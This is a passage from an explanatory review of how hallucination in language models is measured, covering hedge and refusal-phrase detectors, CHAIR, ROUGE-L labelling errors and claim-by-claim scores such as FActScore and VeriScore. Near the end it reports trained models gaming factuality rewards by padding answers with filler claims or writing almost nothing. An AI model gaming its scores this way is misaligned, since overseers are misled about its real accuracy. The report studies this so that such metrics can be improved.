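These averages are well above the 0.56 for hedges in short answers, though the models and questions differ. The results also varied widely. On the object-tracking problems, TRACT scored 0.84 for Nemotron-30B but 0.45, below chance, for Amazon's Nova Pro.

TRACT was more stable than several rivals. RACE, a detector that compares both reasoning and answers across samples, scored 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE on the science questions with Gemma 3 27B. TRACT is stable partly by design, because it first discards the steps that announce an answer. The checks also put methods that look for agreement between final answers at a disadvantage. Under FORCE all ten answers are the same, so a method that counts repeated answers scores exactly 0.5. Counting repeated answers still helps on the original traces, where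 adding the count to TRACT improved its AUROC in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set.

A trend across ten traces can help where a single count doesn't, for three reasons. First, a slope compares a model with itself. A model that habitually writes "perhaps" in every step has a high hedge count but a slope of 0, so its writing style has less effect on the score. Second, averaging ten traces cuts the random variation to about a third, because sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Third, ten traces can disagree with one another, a signal that a single trace can't provide and that doesn't depend on hedges.

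The third and perhaps most important reason is that the results don't isolate the effect of hedges. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the groups of features separately, and on MATH-500 the content group, which contains no hedge feature, reached an AUROC of 0.80 alone. On CausalT5K the structure group did best alone, with 0.66, but the hedge slope is only one of its five features, and the researchers didn't report results for it by itself. TRACT is good evidence that surface features of long reasoning can help predict errors, but weak evidence that hedges do. All four problem sets have fixed correct answers, and the method doesn't check whether any step is valid. If a model made the same mistake in the same way in all ten traces, most of the features would suggest that the reasoning was sound.

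### Refusal phrases and abstentions

Lists of refusal phrases determine which replies count as answers in the hallucination rate. Refusals seem easier to spot than errors because they are often formulaic. *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a study of bias tests, gives some idea of how well such lists detect refusals.

For *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues collected two sets of 360 responses from three small models. The prompts described American or North Korean people, many of them with a mental health condition. The prompts for one set asked how the model would feel about the person in a social situation, and those for the other asked what should be done in cases such as housing assistance. The researchers' program classified a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters.

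In the first set, the program flagged 67 responses, and the researchers confirmed 63 of them by hand, a precision of 94%. In the second set, it initially found 71 refusals. It missed 20 replies that said "I can't assist with that request" because they contained a curly apostrophe (’) and the pattern contained a straight one ('), which computers store as a different character. After the researchers converted all the apostrophes to one form, the program found 91 refusals. The original pattern had therefore caught only 78% of them, and the true share may be lower because both versions could have missed refusals worded differently.

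All 20 missed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B in response to prompts about North Koreans. The corrected pattern counted 58 refusals to 60 such prompts and 33 to 60 prompts about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original pattern gave a ratio of 1.15, so the punctuation mismatch hid most of the difference between the groups. The same error could distort a comparison of two models if only one used curly apostrophes.

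Word matching can also look correct by accident. Kashif and colleagues ran the refusals through HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, and it flagged every one. The program had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary. Without that entry, HurtLex flagged 21% of the refusals in the first set and 25% in the second.

In factual question answering, the length rule would classify some correct answers as refusals. "Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911." is a complete and correct answer about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, but the program would count it as a refusal because it has only 38 characters. The rule made more sense for the longer explanations in the bias study.

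Replies that apologise and then answer are harder to classify. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" would record "I'm sorry for the confusion. She won the chemistry prize in 1913" as an abstention and never check the date. In the first set, 36 of the 297 responses that Kashif and colleagues kept (12%) opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. The researchers recommend a third category for such replies. For a hallucination score, it would be safer still to check the claims that follow the disclaimer.

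People can misclassify abstentions too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, many replies to the shortened questions only asked for missing information, for example "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". The rules called for an abstention label, but both raters marked most of these replies incorrect and a few correct. Sadi and colleagues found the errors in a later AI-assisted audit and relabelled 247 replies, 238 of them to shortened questions. Those 238, plus one reply that hit the length limit without returning text, account for every abstention on the shortened questions, so the raters had mislabelled every request for clarification. Their agreement on correctness was still high (kappa 0.853) because they had made the same mistake.

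### How a miscounted abstention changes the rate

The error rate on the shortened questions depends heavily on how abstentions are counted. Of the 710 replies, 31.8% were right, 34.5% were wrong, and 33.7% were abstentions. The error rate is 34.5% of all questions, or 52.0% of attempted answers. Counting every abstention as an error would raise it to 68.2% of all questions.

Such mistakes can also make a hedge counter look better than it is. Many requests for clarification contain phrases such as "I'm not sure", which are likely to be on a hedge list. If all 247 relabelled replies contained a hedge and still counted as wrong, the detector's recall would rise from 24.7% to 49%, and its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.69. The apparent improvement would come entirely from replies in which the model had sensibly asked what the user meant.

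On questions with a false premise, like the one about Nietzsche meeting Watt, the phrase list counts each refusal it misses as a hallucination. If a model refuses 60 of 100 such questions and invents answers to the other 40, its true hallucination rate is 40%. A list that misses 22% of the refusals, as the straight-apostrophe pattern did, would count 13 of them as hallucinations and raise the measured rate to 53%. If 12% of the invented answers also open with a phrase on the list, about 5 of them count as abstentions, and the measured rate drops to 48%.

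In this example, 18 of the 100 labels are wrong, but the final rate is off by only 8 percentage points because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. With slightly different numbers, they would cancel completely, and the rate would be exactly right even though the program had misread many replies. The mistakes would stop cancelling completely as soon as a new version of the model apologised more often or changed its punctuation.

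## Does comparing words with a reference work better?

Unlike a list of hedges or refusal phrases, a reference contains information about the subject of the question. A program with a stored answer that gives the year 1911, or a list of the objects in a photograph, can compare a model's words with something true. Two such methods, CHAIR for image captions and ROUGE-L for answers to questions, are so common that researchers often treat their output as the correct labels. Both can work well in narrow conditions, but they still compare words, so they make mistakes wherever the same word can belong to a true or a false claim.

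### Counting invented objects

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). It measures faithfulness, with an image in place of a source text. An object in the caption counts as hallucinated if it isn't in the image. There are two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

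CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

The program checks only the 80 types of object that annotators had already outlined in MSCOCO, a large public collection of captioned photographs. It splits a caption into words, makes them singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 types, so "player" becomes "person". It handles compounds separately, so "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog".

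The program identifies the objects in an image from the annotators' outlines and the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table", and caption writers often leave out objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that relying on either source alone made the hallucination rate too high.

In the paper's main example, a captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The program finds three objects in the caption: a person, a cell phone and a bench. The photograph has no bench, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs is 1 because the only sentence contains a hallucinated object. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both.

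CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, gave the false caption 0.87 and the accurate one 0.54. The false caption evidently shared more wording with the human ones, despite the bench. When developers trained one model to maximise CIDEr, its average score rose from 1.08 to 1.17, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. This didn't happen to every model trained this way, but it shows that captions can become more similar to the references while becoming less accurate.

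Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions for 500 images on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding CHAIR to a standard measure slightly raised its correlation with the ratings, from 0.28 to 0.32 for CIDEr. This is only indirect evidence for CHAIR, because the raters scored how much they liked a caption, not whether the objects it mentioned were in the image.

### What CHAIR gets wrong

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several errors that come from matching words without their context. Suppose a caption describes a photograph of an empty park as a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination because the list of objects in the image includes no person, even though the caption never claims that anyone is there. It makes a similar mistake when a caption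 quotes the word "cat" from the text on a shirt. The word "orange" also causes errors, because it names both a colour and a fruit that CHAIR checks for.

CHAIR also misses some hallucinations. If a photograph shows one person on the left and the caption adds a second on the right, CHAIR doesn't flag the error, because it only checks that "person" is on the list of objects in the image and doesn't count how many there are.

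The synonym list also hides some errors. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that the list turns "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" into "dog". This prevents a false alarm when the human caption says "puppy" and the model says "dog", but it also lets a caption name the wrong breed without penalty. CHAIR ignores objects outside its 80 types. A caption that put a guitar in the woman's hands would score 0, because guitars aren't on the list. So would one that gave her the wrong coat, since CHAIR checks neither clothing nor colour.

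How much these errors matter depends on how the score is used. Chen and colleagues found that two of their six models used "orange" for the colour so often that CHAIR kept recording fruit the captions had never mentioned. They removed the word from their main analysis, then repeated the analysis with it and reached the same conclusions. In a comparison of two models, though, one could appear to hallucinate more just because it describes colours or speculates about the scene more often.

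### Replacing the fixed list

Later measures use a language model to recognise objects outside the list. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) and *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describe one such measure, OpenCHAIR. A language model writes varied captions and an image generator turns them into test images, so the test can include objects that MSCOCO's annotators never outlined. When a captioning model describes one of these images, a program extracts the concrete objects from its caption, and a language model judges which of them are hallucinated.

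*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) still uses a reference list but matches objects by meaning. A language model extracts the objects from a caption. The program then pairs them with reference objects from human captions and an object detector so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A caption object with no similar match is probably a hallucination.

Petryk and colleagues report that ALOHa correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of human-checked MSCOCO captions. On nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside the 80 types, the gain was 30.8%. The larger gain on nocaps is consistent with the fixed list being the main obstacle. However, a measure can find more hallucinated objects just by flagging more objects, so these gains alone don't show that ALOHa has better precision.

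These methods are also less simple than CHAIR. Anyone can look up why CHAIR flagged a word, and it always gives the same caption the same score. The language models these methods rely on can make their own mistakes, and a new version may change the results. Neither method has an obvious way to handle the speculative "people" in the empty park unless the language model that extracts the objects also identifies the phrase as hypothetical.

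### CHAIR in 2026

Researchers still use the original list. *Look Carefully* (2026) proposes a way to reduce hallucination in image models and tests it on 500 random MSCOCO images with the usual 80 object types. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) also uses 500 images, with the official word list and synonyms. Chen and colleagues use CHAIR to label objects in captions of 5,000 images, then test hallucination detectors against those labels.

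The captions have changed more than the measure since 2018, when they averaged about nine words. *Look Carefully* and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* both tell models to describe each image "in detail", and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* allows up to 512 tokens. *Look Carefully* describes CHAIRs as the share of captions, rather than sentences, with a hallucinated object. These were the same in 2018, when each caption was a single sentence, but a long caption has many more chances to include a hallucinated object. If each object had an independent 10% chance of being invented, CHAIRi would be 10% whatever the caption's length, but a caption with three objects would contain a hallucination 27% of the time, and one with ten objects 65% of the time.

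A model can also get a good score by mentioning very little, so *ReWEIGH the Evidence* reports average caption length and object recall (the share of the real objects that the captions mention). CC-Eval, another benchmark in the 2025 survey, adds a similar measure of coverage to CHAIR. A fall in CHAIR is much stronger evidence of less hallucination if coverage and length have stayed about the same.

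### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

CHAIR at least looks for particular objects. ROUGE-L treats every word alike. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. It then calculates three numbers:

precision = LCS ÷ words in the answer

recall = LCS ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

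Precision and recall here measure how well the words match, not how well a detector finds false answers. F1 simplifies to twice the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the total number of words in both texts.

ROUGE was designed to score summaries, but researchers also use it to label answers to factual questions. They usually count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE F1 score is below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) use this threshold because earlier studies did, and show how it fails.

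Suppose the question is when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize, and the reference answer is "1911". A correct answer of n words that contains "1911" has an LCS of 1, so

F1 = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

"She won it in 1911" has five words and scores 0.33, so it passes. "She won that prize in 1911" has six words and scores 0.29, so the program labels it a hallucination. Every longer correct answer that gives the date in the same form as the reference also fails. With a two-word reference, an answer can have up to 11 words and still pass, and with a three-word reference, up to 17.

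Suppose the reference is a full sentence, "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911", and the model answers "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1913". Seven of the eight words match, so F1 is 14/16, or 0.875, and the false answer passes easily. Even "Albert Einstein won the physics prize in 1921" would pass with 0.5, because it shares "won", "the", "prize" and "in" with the reference.

Changing the threshold can't fix both problems. A threshold high enough to catch the false 1913 would reject almost any correct answer that didn't copy the reference, and one low enough to accept long correct answers would accept even more false ones. Using recall alone would remove the penalty for length, but any answer containing "1911" would then score 1 against the short reference, including the false "She won it in 1913, not 1911".

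Janiak and colleagues found all these kinds of error in real answers. Penalties for length were the most frequent. One answer was "*Pride and Prejudice* was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference was just "1813". Only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so it scores 0.15. Another answer gave "elevation" as something a topographic map shows, but the reference was "relief", so no words matched. For a question about how many episodes a television season had, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes" and passes.

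### A check against human labels

To measure how often such errors occur, Janiak and colleagues took 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Three people labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as incorrect. The labellers agreed well (kappa 0.799). The researchers then compared these labels with ROUGE-L at the 0.3 threshold and with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which was given the question, the reference and the answer.

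The published percentages fit these counts:

| | ROUGE-L | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers flagged | 67 | 67 |
| Incorrect answers missed | 3 | 3 |
| Correct answers flagged | 100 | 24 |
| Correct answers passed | 30 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.142 | 0.723 |

ROUGE-L found almost every incorrect answer, but mainly because it flagged most answers. Its false positive rate was 77%, compared with 18% for the judge. A program that flagged all 200 answers would have had a precision of 0.35, slightly below ROUGE-L's. As a yes-or-no detector, ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.59 on this sample, and the judge had 0.89.

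But the sample wasn't random. To study disagreements, Janiak and colleagues selected answers to give a balanced representation of cases where ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted. An appendix describes the sample as consisting of such conflicts, but this can't be true of all 200 answers. If the two methods had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each incorrect answer, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.914. The counts are consistent with between 76 and 130 conflicts.

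Selecting conflicts probably made ROUGE-L look worse. On the full datasets, its precision measured against the judge's labels averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study. These figures are higher than 0.401 partly because the full datasets contained a higher share of incorrect answers, which raises precision. The human study is therefore good evidence that ROUGE-L rejects many correct answers, but 0.401 isn't its precision in general.

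The text of the *The Illusion of Progress* preprint states that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but its table shows low precision and high recall. The published version corrects that sentence, though the next paragraph still refers to ROUGE's "high precision". The table is more reliable than the text because its figures are consistent with one another and with the worked cases above.

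### Comparing models by ROUGE-L

The full datasets show how much the choice of labelling method can change a comparison between models. Janiak and colleagues used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, which has longer and more complex questions. They asked each model to answer as briefly as possible, first without examples and then with five, such as answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The table gives the share of answers that each method labelled correct.

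| Questions | Examples in prompt | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | None | 24.2% | 43.2% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| NQ-Open | Five | 28.1% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| TriviaQA | None | 58.8% | 71.1% | 29.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA | Five | 63.7% | 69.4% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD | None | 20.2% | 25.0% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| SQuAD | Five | 22.0% | 18.3% | 16.0% | 22.6% |

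When the prompt includes no examples, ROUGE-L makes Llama look three times as accurate as Mistral on NQ-Open. By the judge's labels, the difference is only about 4 percentage points. Mistral often ignored the request to be brief, so much of the ROUGE-L gap probably reflects answer length.

The examples helped ROUGE-L because they led the models to write short answers in the references' format. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L and the judge differed by 19 points for Llama without examples and by 1 point with them. Similar totals don't guarantee that the two methods accepted the same answers, though. On SQuAD with examples, ROUGE-L accepted more of Llama's answers than the judge did, so it must have accepted some that the judge rejected.

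On NQ-Open, the examples made Llama about 4 points better according to ROUGE-L but 14 points worse according to the judge. Llama refused 139 questions without examples and 692 with them, an increase equal to 15% of the dataset. Since the study counts a refusal as a hallucination, the extra refusals could account for almost all of the 14-point loss. They wouldn't count as hallucinations under a definition that covers only false statements presented as fact.

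ROUGE-L can still be useful for ranking answers, at least short ones. Measured against the judge's labels without a fixed threshold, its AUROC on prompts without examples averaged 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, the best results among the five text-comparison measures Janiak and colleagues tested. BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences, reached 0.62 and 0.68, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, reached 0.77 and 0.73. When the prompts included examples, ROUGE-L improved to 0.92 and 0.88. Much of the trouble in the human study may therefore come from the 0.3 threshold, which is too strict for answers longer than the reference.

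### When bad labels make a detector look good

Many researchers have also used ROUGE-L to label the answers on which they test hallucination detectors. If those labels depend on answer length, a detector that responds to length will seem to detect hallucinations.

Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors twice, changing only the labels. The table shows AUROCs for four of them and for answer length, a simpler measure, on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open without examples. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the answer's words. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Eigenscore and eRank are computed from the model's internal values.

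| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length alone scores 0.934 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.634 with the judge's labels, so the ROUGE-L labels came close to recording whether an answer was long. Semantic entropy also moves from last of the five detectors under ROUGE-L to first under the judge, so a developer who trusted ROUGE-L would have rejected the best detector in the table.

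Of the six detectors, perplexity had the largest fall in score, from an apparently useful 0.852 to 0.584, which is not much better than chance. Janiak and colleagues give the fall as 45.9% because they divide the drop of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is more usual, gives 31.5%.

The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. With no examples in the prompt, and averaged over the three datasets, all six detectors did worse for Mistral under the judge's labels. For Llama, three did worse and three did slightly better, including semantic entropy, which rose from 0.751 to 0.760.

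The judge's labels also contain errors. In the human study, the judge flagged 24 correct answers, and such errors could lower a good detector's AUROC. All the results after the human study depend on these labels. Those results come from two small models answering short questions, mostly in a single run, so they are weak evidence about long answers or the larger models of 2026.

Repeating the answers is a simpler demonstration because it doesn't change the facts. "She won it in 1911" scores 0.33 against the reference "1911". Written twice, it has ten words and scores 0.18, so a correct answer gets labelled a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and measured a detector's AUROC again. On NQ-Open it rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, and it also rose on the other two datasets. The paper doesn't name the detector,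 but a second copy of a sentence contains no new information about the facts for any detector to use.

### Answer length as a signal

Length still carries some information when ROUGE-L has no part in the labelling. With the judge's labels and five examples in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues compared the detectors with three measures of length. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets:

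| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beats every length measure for both models, but not by much. The best length measure also differs between the models, with variation in length working well for Llama but poorly for Mistral. Even so, Eigenscore doesn't clearly beat a word count, as it should to justify needing access to a model's internals.

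The signal probably arises because models answer briefly when the answer is easy and add more text when it isn't. If so, it should depend on the instructions, and it did when Janiak and colleagues asked Mistral the same questions with four different length instructions. The paper gives no unit for the lengths.

| Instruction | Mean length, correct | Mean length, incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
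| As briefly as possible | 29.5 | 65.7 | 69.7% |
| In few words | 28.7 | 60.3 | 69.8% |
| No instruction about length | 104.2 | 140.7 | 63.4% |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196.9 | 197.1 | 60.4% |

Incorrect answers were more than twice as long as correct ones when the model had to be brief, but the difference disappeared when it had to be detailed. A length threshold that worked for brief answers would therefore be useless for detailed ones.

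Accuracy also fell as the answers got longer. In its main text, the paper takes this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination, but in an appendix it argues that length results from other processes and is not a direct cause. An output limit may also explain part of the fall. Half of the detailed answers had lengths between about 181 and 212, a narrow range that suggests such a limit, and some answers may have been cut off before they reached the fact in question.

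A second experiment supports the appendix's view. The researchers had a language model reword 1,000 TriviaQA questions to make them vaguer. Mistral's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4%, and both its correct and incorrect answers got longer. The vague wording came first, so it could have caused both the errors and the extra length. Adding a paragraph of misleading details before the question barely changed accuracy.

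In image captions, the position of a word gives a similar signal. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but hallucinated objects tended to come late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence. Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption, and gives a higher score to objects mentioned later. With CHAIR's labels, its AUROC averaged 0.80 over six models, compared with 0.81 for the best of seven published detectors.

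Some published detectors were apparently doing much the same thing. Two of them measure the model's attention, or how much weight it gives to parts of the image or to earlier words. When Chen and colleagues kept the caption but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, these two detectors performed almost as well for LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the six models. Then they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations now came earlier in the captions, and both detectors dropped to nearly chance.

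## How should a partly true answer be scored?

CHAIRs rises as captions get longer even if CHAIRi stays the same, and any long answer has the same problem. Suppose a model writes answers of 20 claims each, and each claim is true with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The claim error rate is 3%, but the share of answers with at least one false claim is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.456

or about 46%. Both figures describe the same model. If its answers had only 5 claims, the second figure would be 14%, and with 40 claims it would be 70%. Labelling each answer true or false therefore makes a model look worse for writing more. It also treats an answer with one wrong date like an answer that is invented throughout.

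Calculating the share of answers that contain an error from the share of claims that are false, or the reverse, requires knowing how the errors cluster. At a 3% claim error rate, answers of 20 claims each have 0.6 false claims on average. The share of answers containing an error could then range from 3%, if all the false claims fell in answers that were entirely false, to 60%, if no answer had more than one.

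The two rates can even rank models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, with both kinds of rate for four models that could search the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
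| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when scored by claims and slightly worse when scored by responses, but both differences could be noise. If o3's errors were independent, about 70% of its responses would contain a false claim. The chart's figure of 22% is lower partly because it leaves out minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same responses.

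### Scoring one claim at a time

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known way to score each claim in an answer separately. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so labelling whole sentences would be too coarse. The method has five steps, shown here with answer E about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, "Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, the second jointly."

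1. Split the answer into claims. Answer E has five: she won the physics prize, she won it in 1903, she won the chemistry prize, she won it in 1911, and she shared the chemistry prize.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "The second jointly" means nothing alone, so it becomes "Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry."
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim, such as passages from Wikipedia or web search results.
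4. Label each claim by comparing it with the evidence. A person, a language model or an entailment model can do this. The first four claims are supported, and the fifth is not, because she won the chemistry prize alone.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total. Answer E scores 4/5, or 0.8.

A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over all the prompts it answers. With correct labels, the true Curie answers (A and B) score 1, answer C scores 0.75 because it has one wrong date, and the invented answer D scores 0. Every false answer ranks below every true one, so the AUROC on this small made-up set is 1, compared with 0.25 for counting hedges and 0.75 for word overlap. The score improves because the third and fourth steps use information about the world.

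Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, annotators revised it, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

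Min and colleagues also built an automatic version and report an error rate below 2%. That figure depends on choosing the right variant for each model. One variant came within 0.4 percentage points of the human score for ChatGPT but was 9.9 points too low for Perplexity. Another was 0.1 points off for Perplexity but 17.1 points too high for ChatGPT. Someone with a new model and no human labels wouldn't know which to trust, so they recommend trying two variants.

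The 2023 scores are weak evidence about current models. In another of OpenAI's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking has an error rate of 1.0% on the FActScore prompts. It could search the web and a different grader checked its claims, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Even at a 1% error rate, if errors were independent, about 30% of 35-claim biographies would contain at least one mistake.

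### From FActScore to its successors

FActScore's method of splitting text suits biographies, and its evidence comes from Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024, extended the approach to other topics. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the company", and removes claims irrelevant to the question. It then checks the rest with Google searches.

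VeriScore, also from 2024, changed the extraction step to take only verifiable claims, so it skips opinions and advice. It also reads the surrounding sentences while extracting, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriScore's designers argued that SAFE's relevance check also threw out many verifiable claims.

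Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. Only one produced a significant gain over the untrained model on long answers that wasn't a by-product of very short responses, and that gain was small. They also varied the claim-by-claim scoring, and found that changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

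### When the split is wrong

The score of answer E depends on how finely the program splits it:

| How the answer is split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One claim per prize | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One claim per prize, and one for the sharing | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Prizes, dates and sharing all separate | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

*DecMetrics* (2025) identifies this dependence as a general weakness of the method. It adds that a splitter can change the meaning of a claim, leaving pieces that are true but no longer represent the original text. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times. Two of the researchers also examined 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims.

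Splitting an answer into smaller claims can lose context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the program extracts only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that includes the overseas departments will appear to contradict it. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, but one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the entire claim false.

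Liu, Thoma and Rettinger propose a compromise called TriQua, which stores a core statement ("France has a population of 64.5 million") with separate qualifiers for the year and the exclusion. The verifier receives them together but marks each part separately. Suppose the text also states that France is in Europe, and only the year is wrong. VeriScore counts one of two claims as supported, for a score of 0.5, while TriQua counts three of four units, for 0.75. TriQua counts repeated units only once, because a splitter may attach the same qualifier to several claims.

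TriQua and VeriScore were both tested on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. With the largest Qwen model tested, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, and VeriScore's by 9.0. The gain is modest, and the comparison may favour TriQua because the human scores also count small units. Two other systems, Molecular Facts and DnDScore, try to improve the rewriting step by adding just enough context to identify who or what a claim is about. Claimify offers a way to check the splitter by testing whether each claim follows from the text and makes sense alone, and whether the claims together cover everything the text asserts.

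### When the evidence is missing

"Unsupported" can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that the program found no evidence either way. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, Min and colleagues found seven that were unsupported mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention them where expected. For example, the pages on the actress Julia Faye and the 1934 film *Cleopatra* didn't mention each other. Three more labels were wrong. In one case, annotators had rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his own Wikipedia page didn't mention it, but the newspaper's page did.

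Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice of evidence matters by checking claims in biographies first against web search results, then against the person's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites an earlier study, UFO, which also found that verdicts depend on the source of facts.

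One remedy is to give the verifier more text. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a system, FaStFact, that uses long passages from documents because search result snippets often leave out the relevant sentence. Longer passages don't help if the search finds no document containing the fact. This is most likely for obscure people, about whom models also make the most mistakes.

Another option is to add a third label, "unknown", like the one in the formal definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, of which the evidence supports 14, contradicts 2 and doesn't mention 4. FActScore would give it 14/20, or 70%. Leaving out the unknown claims would give 14/16, or 87.5%. The true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how many of the unknown claims are false, and reporting all three counts shows that range.

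### Padding and very short answers

A model can raise its score by adding obvious truths. If answer E also stated that Marie Curie was a scientist, was a woman, was born in Warsaw, worked in France and married Pierre Curie, its score would rise from 4/5 to 9/10, even though it would still contain the false claim.

Amatya and colleagues found true claims that don't address the prompt, which they call "filler claims", in about two fifths of the long responses. One of the five training methods rewarded models for supported claims, and responses with more filler earned higher rewards. When the researchers counted irrelevant claims as unsupported, scores dropped by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general factual questions. These drops are upper limits because the language model that judged relevance removed too many claims. When checked against human labels,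 it was correct on about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

The opposite tactic is to write almost nothing. One trained model averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest share of supported claims, 0.374. The untrained model averaged 27.6 claims, with a share of 0.351. On the general questions, the trained model scored 0.101 when responses without claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when the researchers left those responses out.

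SAFE deals with short answers by adding a measure of recall. If S is the number of supported claims, T is the total and K is the number of supported claims an ideal answer would contain, then

precision = S ÷ T

recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

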